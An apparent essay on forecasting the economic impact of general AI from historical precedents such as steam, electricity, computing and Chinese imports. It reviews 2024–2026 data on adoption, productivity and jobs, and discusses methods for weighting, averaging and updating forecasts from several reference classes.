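Price may matter less for AI than it did for steam. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) looked at firms that connect Anthropic's Claude models to their own software. The tasks these firms gave Claude most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones, so a model's abilities seemed to influence the firms more than its price.

No precedent matches general AI in every respect. Electricity reached nearly every industry but mostly replaced other machinery. Imports replaced whole jobs, though only about 5% of workers were highly exposed. The tractor had wide reach and replaced horses, which fared worst of all because they had no other work to move to. People may have other work to move to, depending partly on whether AI becomes a perfect substitute for them.

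### Adoption by workers and firms

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its survey asked American workers about AI in almost the same words that a government survey had used about computers in 1984. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984, three years after the IBM personal computer's release. The gap was much larger outside work, at 34% for AI and 5% for computers, probably because a computer was expensive and ChatGPT was free.

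The start dates also affect this result. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look much slower. Bick and colleagues say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

In the same survey, use at work rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). (Its 2024 figures are higher than the 27% first published.) At that pace, 1.7 points a quarter, more than half of all workers would be using AI at work by early 2027, a little over four years after ChatGPT's release. So even if every worker eventually uses AI, it would have taken only about four years to reach half of them. By May 2026, 62% of adults used AI at work or at home. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%, and personal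 computers took about 12 years to reach 40%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

By head count, AI is spreading faster than any machine in the table, and only offshoring spread at a comparable pace. But a head count doesn't distinguish someone who uses AI to draft one email a week from someone who has handed it half their job. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their ten most important tasks they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%.

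Firms are further behind. The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses found that 3.7% used AI in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The survey then began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in "producing goods or services", which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. The latest figure, from December 2026, is 25.0% overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Large firms use AI more than small ones do, and about 40% of firms with 250 or more employees were using it in October.

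That series now has a second break. An executive order made the Census Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions from 19 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A plot of the series as one line will show jumps unrelated to adoption.

Surveys of employees show higher AI use than surveys of firms, partly because workers bring in tools that their employers have not bought. In 2023, 21% of American employees told the polling firm Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. The share was 53% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Daily use rose more slowly, from 12% in autumn 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to 16% a year later.

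This wide but light use of AI resembles the early stage of electrification, when factory owners added electric motors to their old shafts. Most workers are likewise adding AI to jobs that their employers have not redesigned.

### Productivity and profits

Time saved gives a better idea of AI's size in the economy. American workers used generative AI in 4.1% of their working hours in late 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the hours that they believed AI had saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of the total, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

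If all the saved time went into extra output, the rise would add roughly a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is close to what steam added at its peak, and to what electricity added excluding spillovers. The true figure is probably lower, because some people spend saved time on other things and people can overestimate how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

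Managers report smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before.

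There are faint signs of something larger. American output per hour grew by 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, according to St. Louis Fed figures cited by Vistage, an executive coaching company. The increase of about 0.7 percentage points is half the size of the one in 1995. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that industries using more AI have had faster productivity growth, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. It doesn't claim that AI caused this, since industries that were already improving may have been quicker to adopt AI.

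The evidence on AI fits computing in the 1980s, when many desks had computers but managers could not find the benefit. It fits equally well with a technology that will never do much, because firms early in the productivity J-curve and firms wasting their money would both show low measured gains.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI's ability to do remote work has grown much faster than its effect on the economy. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

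Suppose a client pays a freelancer $500 for a project and could try an AI agent first, hiring the freelancer only if the agent fails. Trying the agent saves money on average if running it and checking its work costs less than its success rate times $500. At a 2.5% success rate, that limit is $12.50, which covers almost no checking. At 41.3% it is about $206, enough for a few hours of checking. With this rise in the success rate, clients could go from having no reason to use agents to having a good one within about a year, even though agents still fail most projects.

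This is how the tractor displaced the horse, by becoming worth using for one task after another. It also resembles offshoring, since the index consists of work that people already buy from strangers over the Internet. But the jobs Blinder classed as offshorable kept growing about as fast as others, which is a reason for caution. Freelance projects are also more self-contained than most jobs, because someone has already written down what the client wants and the worker doesn't need to know the firm.

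### Jobs

Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports Census Bureau results for November 2025 to February 2026. In that period, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employ, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies didn't refill, and it includes any layoffs that companies blamed on AI to avoid admitting they had hired too many people. The bank's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026, or 132,000 a year. If the China shock eliminated one to two million jobs over the nine years to 2010, it eliminated about 110,000 to 220,000 a year. By the bank's estimate, AI is already eliminating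 jobs at a similar rate, although the losses are spread over many more places.

Building data centres has created jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in the construction work involved has been 319,000 above trend since 2022, but those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

It may also be too early to see the layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until recessions, so few layoffs during an expansion are weak evidence about the next downturn. Goldman's figure of one in 11 workers, or about 9%, happens to match the top of the range that the China shock implied for today's AI.

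Anthropic's 2026 study estimates which jobs are at risk with a measure called observed exposure. The measure starts from a government list of the tasks in each occupation and keeps those that a language model could make at least twice as fast. A task counts as covered only if people use Claude for it often enough in their work. Tasks that Claude does by itself count in full, and tasks where it helps a person count for half. If a clerk spends 40% of the week on a task that Claude automates, 20% on one that it helps with and the rest on tasks that aren't covered, the clerk's job has an observed exposure of 50%.

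Language models are used for far fewer tasks than they could speed up. In principle, they could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematics jobs, but actual use of Claude covered 33%. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and 30% of workers had none. Government forecasters expect employment growth over ten years to be 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of coverage. This link is slight, but the forecasts have no such link with ratings of what language models could do in principle.

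Bick and colleagues doubt measures built from chat logs, because a program that sorts conversations usually doesn't know the user's occupation. One such program classed more than 15% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task on the official list for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Observed exposure probably has similar errors, and it also misses people who use other companies' models.

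Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has not risen measurably in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic's method can detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have revealed a white-collar version of the Great Recession. But the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14%, a barely statistically significant result.

Payroll records show a larger effect on the same group. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no such gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, mostly in occupations where AI does tasks outright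 instead of helping with them.

The evidence that AI caused this is suggestive but incomplete. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is smaller in national surveys, and that some of the trend began before AI was widely used. A review from the think tank Brookings cites research that dates the fall in job advertisements to 2022, before ChatGPT, and attributes it to rising interest rates. But interest rates do not easily explain why the gap kept growing until 2026.

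Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven AI-exposed occupations to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no change in earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

Overall, the employment figures fit computing best. Brookings finds that the mix of American occupations has been changing at about the same pace as in the years after 1984 and 1996, when computers and the Internet spread through business, and more slowly than in the 1940s and 1950s. The figures for young workers fit none of the precedents well. After the China shock, young adults took many of the new jobs in the areas exposed to Chinese imports, while older factory workers lost out. With AI, young workers have so far done worst, perhaps because AI is much better at what people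 learn from books than at what they learn on the job.

### Which obstacles would remain

All of these figures describe AI that still fails at most freelance projects. They are relevant to general AI only if the obstacles slowing today's systems would also slow general AI, and some of them would not.

Errors are the clearest example. Firms now have to check what AI produces, which uses up much of the time AI saves. General AI would by definition do the work about as well as a person, so firms could check its work as lightly as they check their staff's. Another example is learning to use AI. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that learning takes effort. It would take less effort to learn a system that could take instructions like a colleague.

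Missing information is a harder case. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background, and that some firms may first need to do costly work on their data. General AI could do much of that work, and so might speed its own adoption. But it could not read what employees have never written down.

Rules and responsibility would mostly remain under general AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, although exposure scores predicted 61%. Medical secretaries handle private records, and mistakes are expensive. Better AI would make fewer mistakes, but privacy law would still apply. A shortage of chips and electricity would also remain, and could get worse if everyone wanted general AI at once.

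The medical secretaries are better evidence about general AI than the programmers whom AI slowed down in 2025. Company profits fall in between, because nobody knows how much of the disappointing profits is due to weak models and how much is due to firms that have not reorganized.

Evidence from the next few years could help separate the two. Sarma and colleagues recommend naming in advance the events that would change a forecast, such as AI finishing software projects of several weeks on its own. The Remote Labor Index could provide another such event if agents came to match professionals on nine in ten of its projects, at a fraction of the fee. If demand for human freelancers then fell sharply within two years, imports and the tractor would look like the right precedents for remote work. If demand barely changed, the main obstacles would lie outside the AI, and electricity's longer lag would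 deserve more weight.

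## Weighting precedents that disagree

A forecaster who wants one number from these precedents has to decide how much each should count. The main options are to rely on the closest precedent alone, average them all equally, give more weight to those that look most like AI, or shift weight towards those that have best predicted events so far.

Relying on the closest case keeps poor comparisons out of the forecast, but the forecast then depends on one choice. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after deciding that the British port of Milford Haven was the most comparable site, without looking for others. Two researchers pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran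 aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

An equal average needs no judgement about similarity, but it depends heavily on which precedents are included, since a doubtful one counts as much as a good one. Weighting by similarity uses what the forecaster knows about each case, though two people can study the same comparison and choose different weights. Updating the weights as evidence arrives can correct the forecaster's first judgement, but only if the precedents imply different things about events that have already happened.

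### An example with two precedents

Suppose the question is whether general AI, within ten years of going on sale, will do half of the office work that people now do on computers. American factories took decades to electrify, so a forecaster who relies on electricity might say 5%. Chinese competition spread much faster, so one who relies on imports might say 60%. (Both percentages are invented for the example.)

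| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Electricity alone | 5% |
| Chinese imports alone | 60% |
| Equal average | 32.5% |
| Average, with imports judged twice as similar to AI | 41.7% |
| Average, after evidence four times likelier under imports | 49% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 22% |

The last row uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and 60% means odds of 1.5. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the square root of their product, is 0.28, or a probability of 22%.

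### Updating the weights

The 49% comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability that the precedent gave to what then happened:

new weight = (old weight × probability of the evidence under this precedent) / (the sum of the same product over all precedents)

A forecaster can use demand for human freelancers to test the two precedents. Suppose they decide in advance that, within two years of AI agents matching professionals on most freelance projects, demand has a 40% chance of falling sharply if AI follows imports and a 10% chance if it follows electricity. If demand does fall sharply in that time, equal weights of 0.5 become 0.8 for imports and 0.2 for electricity. Applying these weights to the forecasts of 60% from imports and 5% from electricity gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%, or 49%.

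If demand holds up, the evidence favours the electricity precedent, which implied a 90% chance of that outcome, over the import precedent, which implied 60%. Starting from equal weights, the weights become 0.6 for electricity and 0.4 for imports, and the forecast drops from 32.5% to 27%. There was also a 25% chance that demand would fall sharply, which would have raised the forecast to 49%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 25% × 49% + 75% × 27% = 32.5%. This average always equals the original forecast, so someone who is sure that next year's evidence will raise the forecast should raise it now.

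The arithmetic assumes that the evidence changes only the weights, and that 5% and 60% are still the right figures for their respective precedents. It also needs evidence that fits one precedent better than another, which much of the evidence on AI so far does not. For example, most firms report that AI has not changed their employment, which fits the early years of electricity and offshoring after 2007 equally well. The mixed track records of David, Blinder and Leontief don't help much either, because one forecast each is too few to show which kind of precedent is reliable.

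Forecasters can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that fast adoption of AI is twice as likely if imports are the right precedent than if electricity is, and that three surveys all find fast adoption. Treating the surveys as independent raises the likelihood ratio from two to eight and gives a forecast of 54%. But the surveys mostly measure the same thing, so the ratio should stay close to two, which gives a forecast of 42%.

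### When each kind of average is right

Whether to use the ordinary average or the geometric mean of the odds (which is the same as averaging log odds) depends on what the numbers represent. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. Suppose one of two models is roughly right, but nobody knows which. If AI follows imports, the chance is 60%, and if it follows electricity, the chance is 5%. If the two models are equally likely, the laws of probability require the ordinary average, which is 32.5%.

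The post also shows that the geometric mean of the odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Its example, adapted here to dates, uses three precedents and three periods in which AI might first do half of office work: before 2040, the 2040s, and later or never. Each precedent puts 50% on a different period and 25% on each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each period about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, although one of the three must be right. The ordinary average gives each period a third.

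Dietrich and List (2014) are more critical of the ordinary average in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. They think it can be a fair compromise between people but a poor way to combine what those people know. With fixed weights, the answer depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose two precedents give probabilities of 5% and 60%, and new evidence doubles the odds under both. Updating before averaging gives 42%, but averaging before updating gives 49%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 36% in either order.

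The objection no longer holds if we also update the weights on the evidence. Evidence for the event was more likely under the imports precedent, so that precedent should gain weight. The ordinary average then also gives 49% in both orders.

Dietrich and List recommend geometric averaging for people who share the same information but interpret it differently. For people who each have private information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one. For example, if several climate experts each have separate evidence that raises their estimate from a low starting point to 90%, their combined estimate should be above 90%. In a similar case from the LessWrong post, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim and each fall to 25%. Their combined estimate should be 10%, lower than either. But if both had started at 10% and risen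 to 25%, it should be 50%. The combined estimate therefore depends on where the experts started, which can't be worked out from their final estimates alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains the common practice of pushing an average forecast closer to 0 or 1 by differences in what forecasters know.

Commenters on the LessWrong post reply that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median or the average of the log odds has consistently beaten the average of the probabilities. This fits the distinction between people and models, because each forecaster there has already weighed many considerations, and one who gives a very low figure may know something the others don't. A precedent is one possible account of how AI will spread, so a single forecaster combining precedents should use the ordinary average of the probabilities. A group of forecasters who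 have each done that can then average the log odds of their results. Elkin and Pettigrew also conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single rule suits every occasion.

More than one precedent may be right, each for a different kind of work. If AI takes over 60% of the work that people do on computers and 5% of everything else, and computer work is 30% of the total, AI will do 21.5% of all work. The weights, 30% and 70%, are shares of the economy, so the forecaster should look them up or estimate them. More evidence about which precedent is right won't help set them.

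Averaging the dates from different precedents can be misleading. If imports suggest a halfway point after nine years and electricity suggests one after 37 years, the average is 23 years, when neither precedent suggests that much will happen. It is better to average the probabilities for each period and report that the early and late periods are both likelier than the middle.

### When the choice of average matters most

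In the example, using a geometric average instead of an ordinary one lowered the forecast from 32.5% to 22%. The gap is much larger when the figures differ by many orders of magnitude. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and for the share of humanity's resources that it might come to control. One class is the arrival of a much more intelligent species, for which he measured quantities including the share of land that people use and the share of animal biomass made up of people and their livestock.

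The figures in that class run from 50% down to less than one ten-billionth. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, about 400 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the tiny figures, which presumably come from adjustments he made because humans are an exceptional species. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and one ten-billionth is 25%, while their geometric mean is 0.0007%. If the smaller figure were ten thousand times larger, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would be a hundred times larger.

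For a share of resources, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, because it is the expected share if each figure is equally likely to be right. Freitas-Groff seems to lean that way, concluding that AI might control anywhere from 5% to 60% of resources, a range that excludes the 0.0141%. He calls the work rough, and parts of the table are wrong. For example, it gives a mean of 30.5% for a class whose lowest member is 34.3%. The work is more useful for showing how much the method matters than for its estimates.

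A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other figures are, and zeros are common in small classes. None of steam, electricity and computing pushed world growth above 30% a year, so their record gives a chance of 0 in 3. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme figure in the class, but for inventions he uses a starting assumption equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to the count. Applied to 0 in 3, that gives 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%. Adding a whole success and a whole failure, which is just as common, gives 20%, so with only three cases the forecast depends mostly on the starting assumption.

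Freitas-Groff also answers the complaint that people just trade rival reference classes back and forth. He argues that even when they can't agree on one class, the spread of results shows which class someone has to rely on to get a high or low figure. In the two-precedent example, anyone who says 50% must be giving imports more than four-fifths of the weight, and others can ask why.

### Experiments with analogies

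Green and Armstrong tested whether people forecast better when they use analogies in an organized way. They wrote disguised accounts of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose one. Others first listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as that expert's forecast.

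Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time, unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Experts who thought of two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of only one. Accuracy rose to 60% when experts with two or more analogies also had direct experience of the closest one, though that group included only 23 forecasts.

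The experts' own judgement added little. In 22 cases they chose an outcome that contradicted their analogies. They were right in 25% of those cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45%. Years of experience in managing conflicts didn't help, and neither did discussing the problem with other people.

These results are encouraging, but the advantage over unaided judgement rests on only eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to methods at random. People who can think of several analogies may also know more about conflicts, so the 60% may partly reflect that knowledge.

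Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all of an expert's analogies, such as choosing the outcome with the most analogies or the highest total similarity. All four were right 39% or 40% of the time, less often than the closest analogy alone. That seems to support relying on one precedent, but an experiment on sales of electronics suggests using several.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, used 23 older products, such as fax machines and colour televisions, to forecast American sales of 21 newer ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They used the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread:

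new buyers in a year = *p* × (*m* − *Y*) + *q* × (*Y* / *m*) × (*m* − *Y*)

Here *m* is the number of people who will ever buy the product and *Y* is the number who already have. The constant *p* measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and *q* measures how strongly they copy others. If *m* is 100, *Y* is 10, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4, then 1.8 people buy on their own initiative and 3.6 copy others, making 5.4 new buyers. Goodwin and colleagues estimated *p* and *q* from the older products and applied them to the newer ones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of each product's average yearly sales.

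| Older products used | Average error |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 69.3% |
| The most similar | 64.9% |
| The three most similar | 59.4% |
| The five most similar | 53.4% |
| All 23 | 53.3% |
| The best single one, known only afterwards | 30.1% |

Averaging several products beat using one, with little gain beyond five or six. The most similar product did not do significantly better than one picked at random, even though the researchers had compared the products on 13 attributes, including price, portability and purpose. Errors were large throughout, and would probably have been larger in practice, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated *m* from the newer products' actual sales, which nobody knows before a launch.

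The two experiments probably differ because of what people were forecasting. Sales figures are noisy, and averaging cancels some of the noise. When people choose one outcome from a short list, there is less noise to cancel, and a weak analogy can outweigh a good one. The gap between 46% and 40% is also only about six forecasts. The speed and size of an economic transition are quantities, so forecasting them is more like forecasting sales, which favours using several precedents.

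Goodwin and colleagues also found that the newer products spread faster than the older ones. Copying, measured by *q*, was stronger, perhaps because the Internet helped news travel or because prices fell faster. Some of the newer products resembled none of the older ones. A forecaster using old precedents for AI should therefore expect somewhat faster adoption than they suggest, which is what surveys of AI use have found so far. But this evidence covers only how quickly people buy things. Buying a digital camera doesn't require a company to reorganize, so the experiment can't show whether productivity lags have also shortened.

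### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists who combine forecasts of inflation or growth have long noticed that a plain average often does better than a carefully weighted one. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, attribute it to the need to estimate the best weights from past errors. Errors in those estimates can bias the combined forecast and make it more variable. Timmermann, in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that simple methods often do better even when they ignore the tendency of different forecasts to be wrong at the same time.

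Elliott and Liao (2025) found that even the best possible weights can add little, and that where they add a lot, it is best to discard some forecasts and average the rest. This suggests that forecasters should focus on which precedents to drop. A forecaster who can't defend giving electricity 30% of the weight instead of 70% shouldn't assign such weights, because in the example that choice alone moves the result from 43.5% to 21.5%.

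This literature mostly concerns monthly or quarterly statistics, so economists can check hundreds of past forecasts. There are no past transitions to general AI from which to estimate weights. Similarity ratings are the only substitute, and the sales experiment gives little reason to trust them. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), a review of research on new products, warns that managers may choose analogies superficially, because people tend to use less information when choosing than when estimating. It recommends putting formal models at the centre of the forecast.

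The evidence for using comparison cases at all is better. Freitas-Groff cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Other habits may explain those forecasters' success, but an experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, described by Green and Armstrong, avoids that problem. The researchers asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Those asked to recall similar tasks were less overoptimistic and about twice as likely to finish earlier than they had predicted.

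All these tests involve events that people could check within a few years, and most involve many targets, so luck averages out. The transition to general AI is a single event that may take decades. The experiments are useful mainly as support for a procedure, which is to list several cases before forecasting, apply a fixed rule to them, and not assume that the most similar case will be the most accurate. We can't use them to estimate how large the error will be, except to say that it is unlikely to be smaller than the errors for digital cameras.

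### Precedents that overlap

Averaging the precedents equally would count some evidence more than once. Steam and electricity are both parts of industrialization, and the rise in world growth that Hanson studied already includes whatever they added. His curves and Roodman's are two models of much the same data. Computing is more separate, but economists learned to interpret it partly through David's comparison with electricity.

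When precedents overlap, the forecast depends on how many of them are listed separately. If steam, electricity and computing each give 5% and Chinese imports give 60%, averaging all four gives 18.75%, while treating the first three as a single slow precedent gives 32.5%. Adding similar precedents, such as railways and the telegraph, would lower the average further even if we had learned nothing new about AI.

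If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. Three cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones, so the slow group would get 1.5 units of weight against one for imports, and the forecast would be 27%. But nobody can measure the correlation between steam and computing, so the formula mainly shows that the slow group should count as somewhere between one case and three.

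A simpler method is to sort the precedents into families, divide the weight among the families, and then divide each family's share among its members. Each family should contain precedents whose speed had similar causes, because the forecaster is assuming that those causes will also apply to general AI. Steam, electricity and computing belong together because firms had to buy equipment and reorganize. Offshoring and imports belong together because a cheaper source of labour or goods was ready to use. The replacement of horses by engines and the long-run rise in the growth rate can each stand alone. Computing could arguably have its own family, since it needed much less new plant than steam or electricity did, and running the forecast both ways shows whether that choice matters.

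### Weight for "no precedent fits"

Forecasters should also give some weight to the possibility that general AI will resemble none of the precedents. In the sales experiment, forecasts based on the best older product had an average error of 30.1%, even though that product was chosen with hindsight.

The ranking rule for small classes, 2/(*n* + 1), gives a rough size for the reserve, which is 40% for four families and 29% for six separate precedents. These figures could be too low, because the rule assumes that nothing sets the new case apart from the old ones. They could also be too high, because the forecast from each precedent should already include a range of outcomes. A reserve of between a fifth and a third seems reasonable, though this is a judgement.

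The reserve also needs its own forecast, which has to come from reasoning about AI itself. In the two-precedent example, suppose electricity and imports each get 40% of the weight and the reserve gets 20%. The two precedents together contribute 26 percentage points. The total is then 28% if the forecaster's reasoning about AI gives a 10% chance, 36% if it gives 50%, and 44% if it gives 90%. The reserve therefore lets an unusual argument move the forecast, but only by a limited amount.

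Someone with no view on that part can report a range, here from 26% to 46%. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a more general version of this approach, in which a group whose members say 20% and 40% reports the whole interval between them. An interval shows the disagreement but is harder to use for a decision that depends on whether the chance is, for example, above 30%.

An unconditional forecast also needs to allow for inventions that disappoint. Freitas-Groff's rough base-rate estimates of the chance that a major invention proves transformative range from 1.25% to 17.8%. Both his list of inventions and his judgment of each one were subjective.

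The reserve should change with the evidence, like any other weight. It usually shrinks when a precedent predicts events correctly, because a forecaster with no precedent has to spread probability over many more outcomes. It grows when all the precedents predict badly. Suppose something happens that had a 1% chance under electricity, a 2% chance under imports and a 20% chance under neither. Bayes' rule then raises the reserve from 20% to 77%, and most of the forecast should come from reasoning about AI itself. A forecaster who started with no reserve would still have to divide all the weight between electricity and imports, because under Bayes' rule a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

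## What a forecast looks like when all the precedents are used

A forecast that uses every precedent has to begin with questions that can be settled later. The productivity question is whether, within ten years of going on sale, general AI will add an average of at least one percentage point a year to growth in American output per hour over three consecutive years. The addition is measured by growth accounting that includes spillovers. The occupation question is whether, in the same ten years, general AI will make at least a tenth of American workers change occupation or stop working.

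The example assumes that general AI goes on sale in 2030. The ten years then end in 2040, so the rise in productivity growth has to begin by 2037.

All the probabilities below are illustrative. They are based on real histories, but turning a history into a percentage takes judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different numbers.

### The record in one table

| Precedent | Years to half of eventual users | Productivity lag (years) | Peak addition to yearly growth (points) | Share forced to adjust |
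|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 60 to 120 | 60 to 80 | 0.38 | No national figure |
| Electricity | 23 to 37 | 23 to 40 | 0.3 to 0.98 | No national figure |
| Computing | 21 to 41 or more | 14 to 44 | 1.5 to 2.3 | No national figure |
| Offshoring after 2007 | Unknown | None visible | No estimate | No visible effect on job growth |
| Chinese imports | Under 9 to under 19 | None traced to imports | Probably small | 1% to 2% of workers lost jobs |
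| Petrol engines replacing horses | 30 to 50 | 10 to 20, until horse numbers fell | No estimate | Almost nine-tenths of horses |
| Ox ploughs | Probably many centuries | Unknown | Under 0.3 | Probably most farming households |
| Rise in world growth, as it happened | About 170 | Unclear | 3 to 4.6, in total output | Nearly everyone, over two centuries |
| Rise in world growth, repeated | A few | Unclear | 14 or more, in total output | Nearly everyone |

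The ox plough gets no probability of its own because the farming era in Hanson's growth curves already includes it. The other precedents fall into four families: machines (steam, electricity and computing), cheaper labour (offshoring and imports), engines replacing horses, and the rise in world growth.

### Will it add a point to productivity growth?

For most precedents, the probability is the chance that the rise comes in time multiplied by the chance that it is large enough.

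Steam gives the lowest probability, 2%. Even after mills could buy a good engine, stationary steam power took 10 to 30 years to approach its largest contribution, and Crafts puts the peak for all steam power at 0.38 percentage points. The 2% comes from multiplying a one-in-ten chance that the effect arrives in time by a one-in-five chance that it is large enough.

Only one part of electricity's timeline clearly applies to software, the 5 to 15 years that firms spent reorganizing. Two of the ten years in that range come by 2037, so the chance of being in time is 20%. Electricity's peak was at most 0.98 points, so the chance of reaching a full point is about even. Multiplying the two chances gives 10%.

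Computing's three lags, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, end in 2036, 2046 and 2066. Only one of these dates is early enough, which gives a one-in-three chance on timing. Computing's peak was well above one point, so the chance of being large enough is 90%. Multiplying the two chances gives 30% for computing. The average for the three machines is 14%.

Aghion and Bunel draw a much more hopeful forecast from electricity. In *AI and Growth*, they calculate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth if it matched the electricity wave of the 1920s in Europe. They count a thirty-year lag from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect the gains within the next few years. The same lag counted from ChatGPT's release would end in 2052.

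For cheaper labour, the main doubt is about size. A simple sum gives the yearly gain:

gain = share of all wages that AI takes over that year × saving on that work × labour's share of income

Haskel and Corrado call this kind of method task accounting and say that most published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use it. Suppose AI does the work for 30% of the wage and labour receives two-thirds of income. One percentage point of growth then requires AI to take over work worth about 2.1% of all wages every year, and the displaced workers to find equally productive jobs. The China shock eliminated the jobs of only 0.1% to 0.2% of workers a year.

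General AI would expose many more people than Chinese imports did. If it exposed half of all workers and, as with imports, between a sixth and a third of those lost their jobs, 8% to 17% of workers would lose their jobs over nine years, or 0.9% to 1.9% a year. That corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of growth. Growth in the best three years would be above the average, so the import precedent gets 35%. Offshoring, which had no visible effect on job growth, gets 5%, and the family averages 20%.

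The calculation assumes that displaced workers find new jobs. If they stop working instead, output per hour can still rise, because AI maintains output while hours fall. A yes to the productivity question could therefore mean that workers are worse off.

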